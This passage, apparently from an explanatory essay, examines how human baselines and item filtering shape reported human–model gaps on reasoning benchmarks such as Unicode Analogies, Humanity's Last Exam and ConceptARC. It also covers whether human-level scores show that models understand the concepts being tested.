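Spratley and colleagues also trained a "blind" network that saw the four candidates but none of the five pictures that establish the rule. If it scores above chance (25%), the candidates alone must contain clues to the answer. The "best model" column below excludes this network.

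| Rule | People | Best model | Blind network | Gap between people and best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 55% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 20.5 points |
| Progression (the value rises or falls) | 65% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 36.5 points |
| Arithmetic | 54% | 29.7% | 24.3% | 24.3 points |
| Same three values in both rows | 55% | 36.9% | 28.1% | 18.1 points |
| Union (the third picture combines the first two) | 42% | 34.2% | 29.7% | 7.8 points |
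| All rules | 55.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 24.4 points |

On progressions, no model that saw the whole puzzle beat the blind network, so the models had apparently learned nothing useful about that rule. Spratley and colleagues suspect that people did well because they are good at counting, a known weakness of neural networks at the time. They think people found unions unintuitive partly because the instructions didn't fully describe the possible rules. The instructions may therefore partly explain the small gap on unions.

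The mix of concepts also affects the gap. People outscored models by only 13 points on features of the whole picture, such as the amount of ink, but by 28 points on local features, such as the number of dashes. A benchmark made up mostly of whole-picture features would have shown a much smaller gap.

The choice of characters made an even bigger difference. Spratley and colleagues normally built the training and test puzzles from separate sets of characters. When they let the sets overlap, a network called RelBase improved from 34.5% to 52.2% on constant-value puzzles, close to the human 55%. The gap on that rule would have shrunk from about 20 points to 3, mostly because the network had seen the characters before, so they were right to keep the sets separate.

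### Margins of error

The human score rests on 450 answers, 15 from each person. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the human score would be

1.96 × √(0.555 × 0.445 / 450) ≈ 0.046,

or ±4.6 points. The true margin is wider because answers from the same person tend to go together, so recruiting one unusually good solver adds 15 unusually good answers. If people's underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points, for example, the margin would be about ±7. A gap of 24 points is still far too large to be a fluke.

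The scores for individual rules are much less certain. *Supplementary Material for Unicode Analogies* (Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, 2023) shows 94 sample puzzles, apparently one for each combination of rule and concept, and nine of them are unions. If the 450 answers were spread evenly over the combinations, only about 43 were for unions. The margin of error on the 42% score for unions would then be about ±15 points before allowing for clustering, so it's unclear whether people beat the best model on unions.

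### Correcting for guessing

The guessing formula from the HumanVQA comparison implies that people knew about 41% of the answers and the best model about 8% ((0.311 − 0.25) / 0.75), so the gap grows from 24 points to about 33. This does not strengthen the evidence for a gap, because dividing by 0.75 increases the margin of error by the same factor. But the corrected gap is easier to compare with results from puzzles like ARC's, where blind guessing almost never works.

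The correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all four candidates. But people can often rule out one or two candidates, and models can choose one option letter far more often than the others. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the answer options for 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose option A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, because A was correct more often than the other options. Its corrected score would be nearly 6%, even though it hadn't seen the questions.

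For Unicode Analogies, the blind network, which was never shown the rule, is a better baseline for models than the 25% expected from guessing. On features of the whole picture, it scored 34% and the best model scored 39%, so about nine of that model's 14 points above guessing could be scored without the rule.

### The Challenge split

To make the Challenge split, Spratley and colleagues ranked problem types (combinations such as "progression in the number of dots") by human accuracy minus model accuracy and kept the top half. They wanted to find weak spots in vision systems and guide developers towards more human-like perception. They also hoped to remove unintuitive puzzles, assuming that people do better on intuitive ones.

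On the Challenge split, people scored 71.9% and RelBase, now the best model, scored 31.7%. Spratley and colleagues call this the largest human–model gap they know of on matrix puzzles. Nearly all of the increase in the gap from the full benchmark came from the human score, which rose by 16 points, while RelBase's score rose by only 0.9 points from 30.8%.

Some of those 16 points presumably reflect a real difference, because people find some types easier than others. But sorting types by results also picks out those where participants got lucky, and the 450 answers averaged only about five per type across about 94 types.

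An example with no real gap shows what luck can do. Suppose that people and a model both have a true accuracy of 50% on every type. Four people answer one puzzle of each type, and the model's accuracy is known exactly. The human results will then fall out like this:

| Correct answers out of four | Share of types | Kept in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | All |
| 3 | 4/16 | All |
| 2 | 6/16 | Half, chosen at random |
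| 1 | 4/16 | None |
| 0 | 1/16 | None |

The average human score on the types that survive is

(1 × 100% + 4 × 75% + 3 × 50%) / 8 = 68.75%.

People now appear to lead by almost 19 points, although they are no better than the model on any type. On the discarded half, they appear to trail by the same amount. If new participants tried the types in the top half, they would average 50% and the gap would disappear.

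We can repeat the calculation with figures closer to the real ones. If all types were equally hard, with a true human accuracy of 55.5% and five answers each, the half with the best human results would average about 73%. The reported figure was 71.9%, so luck alone could have produced the whole rise in the human score. Luck probably wasn't the only cause, since the types seem to differ in difficulty, but we can't separate the effects of luck and difficulty using the published figures.

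Testing new participants on the selected types would have removed this bias, but Spratley and colleagues don't report doing so. Spratley's doctoral thesis, *On the Use of Progressive Matrix Problems in Understanding Abstraction and Generalisation* (2024), repeats the 71.9% figure and doesn't mention a new test either. The 40.2-point gap is therefore a biased estimate of how far people were ahead, even on the Challenge types.

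Having only five answers per type matters somewhat, even if the aim was only to find weak spots. If people's true accuracy were 55.5% on every type, about five of the 94 types would get a perfect human score by luck. "Horns" and "negative space" were among people's five best concepts, but each appears in only one of the 94 sample puzzles, so their rankings may be based on about five answers each. The finding that people were better at counting is more reliable because it draws on many types.

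All of these model results are from 2023, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models on Unicode Analogies. Neither gap can therefore be used to compare people with the models of 2026, which are far more capable than small networks trained on a few thousand puzzles.

### Keeping the items that people solve

ARC Prize dropped items that too few people could solve. This is a sensible way to remove broken or needlessly obscure items, but it inflates the human baseline if the baseline is calculated from the same answers used to filter the items.

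*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, shows how the choice of items can raise the human baseline. The researchers wanted elementary questions on which a model's failure would be surprising, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions and got 80.3% right. The researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of the four had solved, then removed others in a quality audit. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 questions, calculated from the same answers, was 90.8%.

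The ten-point rise came from the three-of-four rule, not the audit. All four people had solved 159 of the candidate questions and exactly three had solved another 92, so human accuracy on the 251 questions that passed the rule was already 90.8% before the audit.

The counts also help show how much of the rise was luck. If we choose three of the four people at random for each question, all three will have solved 182 questions on average (the 159, plus a quarter of the 92). The fourth person solved 159 of those, or 87%. This is a fair test of the fourth person because their answer played no part in the selection. Kelly and colleagues used a more lenient rule that also let in questions one of the four had failed, so new people would probably do a little worse than 87%. Fitting a beta distribution (a standard curve for how proportions vary) to the counts suggests about 85%. On that estimate,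 roughly half of the rise was luck and half came from removing questions that really were harder. The audit may have pushed true accuracy back up a little by removing ambiguous questions.

At least one of five models also had to fail each question at least once in four tries. Both filters therefore favoured people. Yet the five best models in the final test, which were newer, answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people, so their lead is probably real. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models also answered three variants of each question, while people saw only the original.

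### Keeping the items that models fail

Questions that all the strongest models get right are of little use for comparing them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) formalises the idea that an item distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to what the leading ones can manage. By early 2025, models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic and professional knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts. They first tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and that went on to human review.

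Filtering out questions that models could answer was a good way to build a hard test, and it left plenty of room for later models to improve, but it also guaranteed low scores at launch. Phan and colleagues took those scores as a sign of a significant gap between models and human experts. There surely was a gap, but its size on these questions also reflects the filter. The models had evidently answered most of the questions that contributors tried on them, and the score leaves out those successes.

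The filter is also harder on the models that took part in it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters that keep an item only if few enough models on a panel solve it. One model's result affects whether an item is kept only when the other results leave it on the borderline, in which case the item is kept if the model fails it and removed if the model solves it. Counting a model's own result in the filter can therefore never raise its score on the remaining items, as long as the designer scores the same answers that were used for filtering.

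Li measured how much being on the panel lowers a model's score by replacing a panel member with an outside model and checking how the member's score changed. With eight models on the panel, membership lowered a model's score by about 4 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 6.5 on MMLU. With 96 models on the BigCodeBench panel, the drop was only 0.4 points. A small panel can thus make a member look several points further behind people than an equally good model that wasn't on the panel.

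Scoring new answers doesn't fully solve the problem. When the panel voted on answers to one style of programming prompt and Li scored the models on another, panel members still lost 1.2 points. Models that had never voted also scored about 0.7 points lower when half the panel came from their own family than when the panel was more varied, presumably because related models tend to fail the same questions.

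Filtering out easy questions can change which model comes out ahead, though mostly when weak models are involved. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. When Li compared 75 models on the original MMLU questions that survived, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped places, whereas random selections of the same size swapped at most 39. The weak models were close to guessing on the harder questions, so small differences in their scores mean little. Among the models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, no more than random selection would produce.

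Removing the items that one model can answer doesn't guarantee that the rest are hard for another model. Ovcharov removed the examination questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, which is worse than random guessing, because the filter had removed many of the questions it had answered correctly this way. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same set, also from the options alone. Similarly, the blind network's poor results on Unicode Analogies are weak evidence that a current model couldn't find some answers from the candidates alone.

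### Filters and faulty answer keys

Keeping only items that people answer correctly tends to remove those with wrong answer keys, because careful people will usually fail to match a wrong key. Keeping only items that models fail will leave those flawed items in the benchmark.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and that a model solves 80% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong key. A filter that keeps only the questions the model is marked wrong on would keep 196 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 2% to 9%. If the model solves 95% of the sound questions, only 49 of them remain and the share rises to 29%. As models improve, designers who filter questions this way need to check their answer keys more carefully.

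Errors of this kind do get through. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, 16 of which had an answer that was wrong or physically impossible. This doesn't prove that the filter caused the errors, and experts had reviewed the questions before publication. Kelly and colleagues' audit rejected 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed the human test, for reasons that included ambiguity, wrong answer keys and unfaithful variants. The human test had covered only one question in each group, and every variant had been chosen because some model failed it.

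### Selecting items without inflating the gap

Testing new people on the selected items and running the models again removes the part of the gap that comes from lucky and unlucky answers, but it can't make the items representative. Suppose people and a model each solve 80% of 1,000 puzzles, and success by one is unrelated to success by the other. People will solve about 160 puzzles that the model fails, and the model will solve about 160 that people fail. A designer who keeps only the puzzles that people solve and the model fails gets a gap of 100 points. If the results are perfectly repeatable, fresh testing will confirm that gap for the selected puzzles, even though there was no gap on the original 1,000.

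Testing new participants on the Challenge split would also have given a fair estimate, but only for the selected types. The 24.4-point gap is the better figure for Unicode Analogies as a whole because the types used to calculate it weren't chosen based on their results.

If new participants are too expensive, a designer can split the existing ones, using half to choose the items and the other half to estimate the human score. With five answers per type, this would have been a crude way to choose items, but the selection wouldn't have inflated the score. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) applies the same idea to models. It describes a study of how commercial models change between versions, which needed benchmarks that the models neither always passed nor always failed. The researchers screened 11 benchmarks with 30 random items each, chose three, and excluded the screening results from the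 main analysis.

Li recommends that designers name the models used in a filter, state the exact rule and publish each model's result on each item. Anyone comparing models should then report the models used in the filter separately. The equivalent for a human–model gap is to publish human and model scores both on all the candidate items and on those that passed the filter. Kelly and colleagues did this for people, so readers can estimate how much their filter raised the human score.

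## What a human-level score shows about understanding

When someone concludes from a human-level score that a model understands a concept, the reasoning usually has four steps:

1. Solving the items requires the concept.
2. People solve them by using it.
3. The model scores as well as people do.
4. Therefore the model has the concept.

ConceptARC's designers reasoned much like this about each of its 16 concepts.

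Whether a model scores as well as people can depend on the number of attempts allowed, as it did for o3 on ConceptARC. Even an undisputed human-level score is weak evidence of understanding if a solver can reach the answers without using the concept. It is hard to check whether a solver can do this when the answer key contains grids but no rules.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or ability. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" may know that the past tense is "swam". A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent.

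Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines neglect this distinction, especially when a machine fails. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported things to fall. They may drop their toys only because of poor motor control. Other failures reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried teaching one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't the main obstacle.

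Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or choosing a suitable version of the task for each. These precautions mostly protect against unfair failures. When a machine reaches a human-level score, researchers also have to rule out ways it could have succeeded without using the concept.

### Whether the items require the concept

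On RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles, people averaged 84%, but networks given only the candidate answers could score over 90%. The software made the wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the right answer, so a solver could find the answer without the matrix by picking the most common shape, size and colour among the candidates.

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested two networks that couldn't use this trick because they scored each candidate separately: MRNet, which was later tested on Unicode Analogies, and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). Odouard and Mitchell wrote 290 problems that expressed two concepts from the networks' training, sameness and progression, in new ways. In one sameness problem, for example, the inner shape of each figure matched the outer one.

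| Network | RAVEN test set | New sameness problems | New progression problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

SCL scored above the human average on RAVEN but lost more than 20 points when the same concepts appeared in a different form. Odouard and Mitchell conclude that its grasp of the concepts was poor. But they hadn't tested people on the new problems and only believed people would find them relatively easy. If people's scores had also dropped to 65%, the new problems might just have been harder. ConceptARC, which the two published with Arseny Moskvichev a year later, has both varied puzzles and human scores.

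More recent tests demand greater consistency. ConceptARC-100 has ten test inputs per task, and Mondorf and colleagues found that every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks, although the best averaged 63% on individual inputs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses software to generate many versions of a problem about putting things in order, and requires the model to solve all of them. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic tests when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

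An all-or-nothing standard is harder to pass with a shortcut, but it also fails some solvers who understand the rule. A person who knows the rule but has a 10% chance of a careless slip on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Interpreting 24% as a lack of understanding therefore requires human scores under the same standard.

A short test can be enough to show whether a person understands a concept, because people's misunderstandings are predictable. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would and still pass an exam designed for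 people. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but it is scaled so that random guessing scores 100%, which means the models got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong.

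These results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that those models could use a concept. They are less convincing as evidence that the models differ from people, because they assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy but don't notice when somebody commits it. The results are also limited to models from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (2026) adapts the method to ARC by testing whether a model that can state a puzzle's rule can also recognise grids that follow it, produce and edit such grids, and invert the rule.

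### Reading the rules behind the answers

In all of these tests, researchers infer what a solver understands from its pattern of right and wrong answers. Beger and colleagues instead asked three models (o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to write down the rule behind each of their ConceptARC answers. Each model received the puzzles once as text and once as images. The team compared the models' rules with those people had written in the 2023 ConceptARC study.

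The team sorted the rules into three categories. One puzzle that can illustrate them shows coloured shapes overlapping like sheets of paper, and the solver has to work out which shape is at the bottom.

- A **correct-intended** rule uses the designers' idea, which here is to find the bottom shape.
- A **correct-unintended** rule fits the demonstrations in some other way. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the rectangle around them. This works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one.
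- An **incorrect** rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. "Pick the largest shape" would be incorrect if the bottom shape were smaller than another shape in any of them.

Claude's density rule would have given the right answer on all three of the task's test inputs, so no one could have detected its flaw from the score alone. The rule would fail on a stack with a thin, hollow frame on top, because the frame would have the lowest density.

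One member of the team categorized each rule by comparing it with the designers' own statement of the intended rule, and a second member reviewed the choice. The team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus. The independent check covered 192 rules, four for each of 48 test inputs (one from each of the three models and one from a person). Pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time in this check, with a kappa of 0.70.

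Two annotators therefore disagreed on about one rule in seven. If these disagreements were random, they would tend to make people and models look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference between them. A bias against models would be a bigger problem, and it is hard to hide from coders whether a person or a model wrote a rule. For example, some of the human rules begin by telling the reader to press the Copy button.

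### When accuracy is too generous and when it is too harsh

The first column of the table shows how often each solver produced the correct grid. The other columns show what kinds of rule accompanied those correct grids. The models could write and run Python code.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, from text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
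| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, from pictures | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Judging o3 by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how often it grasped the intended idea.

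Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours in the text version. In one puzzle about above and below, o3's rule was to find the colour with the largest code and recolour certain cells above it. This worked only because the colour that mattered had the larger code in both demonstrations. Unintended rules were especially common in puzzles about shapes stacked on top of one another, where they made up 71% of the models' correct rules for the text version.

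To test how much the digits matter, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the original ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The choice of symbols shouldn't affect anyone who has understood the puzzle. Beger and colleagues think training had made the model rely too heavily on the standard digits. But it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them, so shortcuts based on the digits can't account for most of its score there.

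On images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%.

About half of the 40.0% comes from right grids and half from wrong ones. Some of the right grids in the 29.2% came with unintended rules, so the 40.0% isn't simply the 29.2% plus some near misses. When o3 gave the intended rule but the wrong grid, it had often misread the image. The coders found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. These errors show the same kind of gap between competence and performance as the infants' dropped toys do.

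### How solid the comparison with people is

The 7% for people is the lowest the figure could be, because it assumes that none of the rules the coders couldn't classify were unintended or incorrect. These rules, which were missing or too unclear, make up 18.8% of the total.

| If the unclassified rules were | Unintended or incorrect rules among people's right answers |
|---|---|
| All intended | 7.3% |
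| Like the rules that coders could classify | 8.9% |
| All unintended or incorrect | 26.1% |

In the last case, people would be level with o3, whose 27.2% is based on 363 right answers and has a margin of error of about five points. People would also look worse than Claude, whose figure is 18.6%.

That case is very unlikely. For people just to match Claude, 60% of the unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect, compared with 9% of the rules the coders could classify. Someone who struggles to explain a rule may well have understood it less clearly, but a jump from 9% to 60% is hard to believe. So people probably relied on the intended ideas more often than these models did when answering correctly. But we don't know whether the difference from o3 was 20 points or, say, 12.

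The researchers who tested people also didn't ask for a rule when the grid was wrong, though many shortcuts produce wrong grids. When o3 got a text puzzle wrong, 52% of its rules fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way but failed on the test input. These failures account for nearly half of all o3's unintended rules, so its accuracy score gave no credit for many of them.

Many of Ahn and colleagues' participants submitted the same wrong grids, which suggests that people's wrong answers may come from shortcuts too. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt to recover the ideas behind such answers. For each ARC puzzle, the researchers started with a program that solved it and used software to edit the program to reproduce the wrong grids that people had submitted. The edited programs were often shorter than the originals,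 which suggests that people had followed a simpler rule than the intended one. However, the editing method could shorten a program but not lengthen it, so it couldn't have detected people who used a more complicated rule. The researchers did compare the results with programs edited in the same way to fit the right answers.

Across the whole benchmark, people produced the right grid 73% of the time, and at least 74.0% of those grids came with the intended rule, so people had that rule at least 54% of the time. The figure would be 95% if every unclassified rule and every wrong answer also came from someone who had the right idea. The corresponding figure for o3 was 57% from text and 40% from images. People probably had the intended rule more often than o3 did from text, but we can't confirm it from these data. From images, o3 was behind by at least 14 points.

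The image result is also the fairer comparison, because people saw pictures too. A solver who reads digits is more likely to write about rows and cells than about shapes. Beger and colleagues found this difference in vocabulary, using word lists they drew up after reading the rules. Firestone's advice to give each solver a suitable version of the task works well for comparing accuracy, but it makes the solvers' rules harder to compare, because the content of the rules depends on the format.

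Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if they had to read digits. They reply that other researchers had used high scores on these same digits to claim that models reason with human-like abstractions. This answers those claims well, because the models used shortcuts whatever people would have done. But it doesn't make 7% against 27% a sound measure of how people and models differ.

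Comparing the models' results on text and images could in principle show how much the digits contributed. Unintended rules made up 20% of Gemini's right answers on text and 4% on images, but that 4% is a single rule out of 28. For o3, the share hardly changed (21% and 19%). But o3 could use Python to turn the picture back into numbers, and the prompt suggested describing the output grid with digits, so o3 may have been working with digits in both cases.

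### Whether the written rule is the real one

A model's written rule might not be how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model, on both text and images. (On images, this must make allowances for misreading, since half of o3's intended rules came with a wrong grid.)

A match between a model's stated rule and its output grid is reassuring, but it can't show which of two rules the model used if both produce that grid. An unintended rule that gives the right answer always produces the same grid as the intended one. A model could have found the bottom shape in the stack by its position and then described it by its density, or found it by density and described it by position. People's stated rules can also differ from the ones they used, since people may notice a pattern without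 being able to put it into words.

The rules also change from one run to the next. In three runs on 48 test inputs, o3's rules fell into the same category all three times for only 54% of the inputs. Across all the settings in which o3 read the puzzles as text, it stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test inputs. In many cases o3 could find the intended rule but didn't do so reliably, so writing a different rule once doesn't show that it lacked the concept.

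(At least one person stated the intended rule for 99% of the inputs, but that is a collective figure, like the 100% for ARC-AGI-2.)

### Who decides what was intended

A rule counts as intended only if it matches what the puzzle's designers had in mind. Moskvichev and Mitchell, who designed ConceptARC with Odouard, also co-wrote the study in which the rules were judged. A critic could say that o3 lost credit for failing to guess what a few researchers intended.

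Beger and colleagues reply that they treat unintended rules not as wrong but as evidence that a solver isn't using the human-like abstractions the benchmark was meant to test. In their human data, 91% of the rules that coders could classify matched the designers' intention. This supports their reply, because the intended reading is evidently also the one most people use.

Some of the individual judgments are more debatable. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini wrote a rule that turns a magenta cell black if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as an unintended rule, a substitute for the concept of containment. But it's close to a good definition of "outside", since a point is outside a closed curve if you can get from it to the edge of the page without crossing the curve. Most people wouldn't put it that way, but it's hard to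 say what understanding Gemini was missing.

Another objection is that all three models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 score far higher on ARC puzzles. Beger and colleagues reply that the distinction between performance and competence applies to any model. They're right that a score of 98% doesn't by itself show which rules a model used. But the share of right answers that come from shortcuts may not be 27% for current models. The results on images are probably the most outdated, because GPT-5.6 Sol has since done better from images than from text in one set of tests on ARC-AGI-3.

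### Valid rules that people wouldn't use

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to require human-like rules. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it solves a problem differently from people. On this view, competence depends on how general a method is, not on whether it resembles ours. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. A model that has memorised a table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table.

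Millière and Rathkopf's standard for understanding seems better than Beger and colleagues', and it changes how we should judge some of the unintended rules. Claude's density rule fails both standards, because a hollow frame on top of the stack would defeat it. So does o3's rule about the largest colour code, which stops working if someone swaps the colours. But Gemini's rule about reaching the edge works for any closed shape, so it arguably shows understanding even though the designers didn't intend it.

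The 27% therefore includes both rules that are merely unusual and rules that would fail on a slightly different puzzle, and only the second kind is evidence against competence. Researchers could separate them by testing each rule on new puzzles that keep the concept but remove the coincidence the rule may depend on. ConceptARC-100 would be a good first choice for this because its software can generate many more examples of every task.

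Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating every failure as a lack of competence, a mistake they call auxiliary oversight. They discuss a dispute over puzzles in which the solver continues a pattern in the alphabet. Language models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled it. One group, which included Mitchell, took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models were bad at for unrelated reasons. Similarly, GPT-5.2 may have scored lower with symbols in place of digits simply because unfamiliar symbols are harder for it to read.

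So errors are possible in both directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, seeing human traits in a model too readily, with dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated view of human ability, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". Assuming that people solve the items by using the concept invites this bias. On ConceptARC, that assumption is roughly true for people's correct answers. But people got more than a quarter of the grids wrong on their first attempt, and we know much less about the reasoning behind those answers.

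Beger and colleagues agree that methods unlike ours can be desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein data, but argue that models still need human abstractions to generalise and to give explanations people can follow. The argument about generalising is doubtful, since Gemini's rule about reaching the edge generalises well. The argument about explanation is stronger. One of o3's rules found a repeating pattern by deleting the background, trimming each row to its shortest repeating unit and then doing the same for the columns. A person might need several minutes to check this rule, but only a few seconds to check "copy one of the repeated objects".

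### Whether matching people is the right aim

Other critics accept that human baselines may measure something but think researchers should pursue a different goal. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. They argue that benchmarks steer research, and that testing AI systems on their own steers it towards replacing people instead of making them more capable. Joint tests would also let researchers measure directly whether a system is helpful and whether people can interpret what it does.

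Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They think that the usual focus on superhuman performance without human help has an implicit goal of replacing people, and that evaluating human–AI teams would lead to much better outcomes for society. They would keep tests of AI systems on their own, which remain useful for cheap screening and necessary for systems such as self-driving cars. Their suggested first experiment uses real software problems to compare people alone, AI alone, and two ways of working together.

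These are mainly arguments about what researchers should build, so they don't settle whether a model that matches people on ConceptARC understands its concepts. A team's score can't settle it either, because the person may have supplied the understanding. Team tests would also still need human baselines, because a team that solves 80% of a set of problems is impressive if people working alone solve 50%, but not if they solve 85%. This is presumably why the proposed experiment includes people working alone.

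The strongest practical objection is cost, because every new model would need new human participants, whereas a benchmark can reuse one human score for years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for the early rounds and real people before a system goes into use. They admit that current simulations don't capture fatigue or the variety of real users. There is also a risk that team scores will measure how good the participants are at using AI.

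A team test could show whether a model's unusual rule matters in practice, which rule coding cannot. Researchers could show people a ConceptARC puzzle with a model's answer and its written rule, then ask whether the answer is right and what the rule would produce on a new grid. If people did just as well with unintended rules as with intended ones, the mismatch would matter little when people and models work together. People would probably do badly with a density rule, because it would mislead anyone who trusted it on a grid with a hollow frame.
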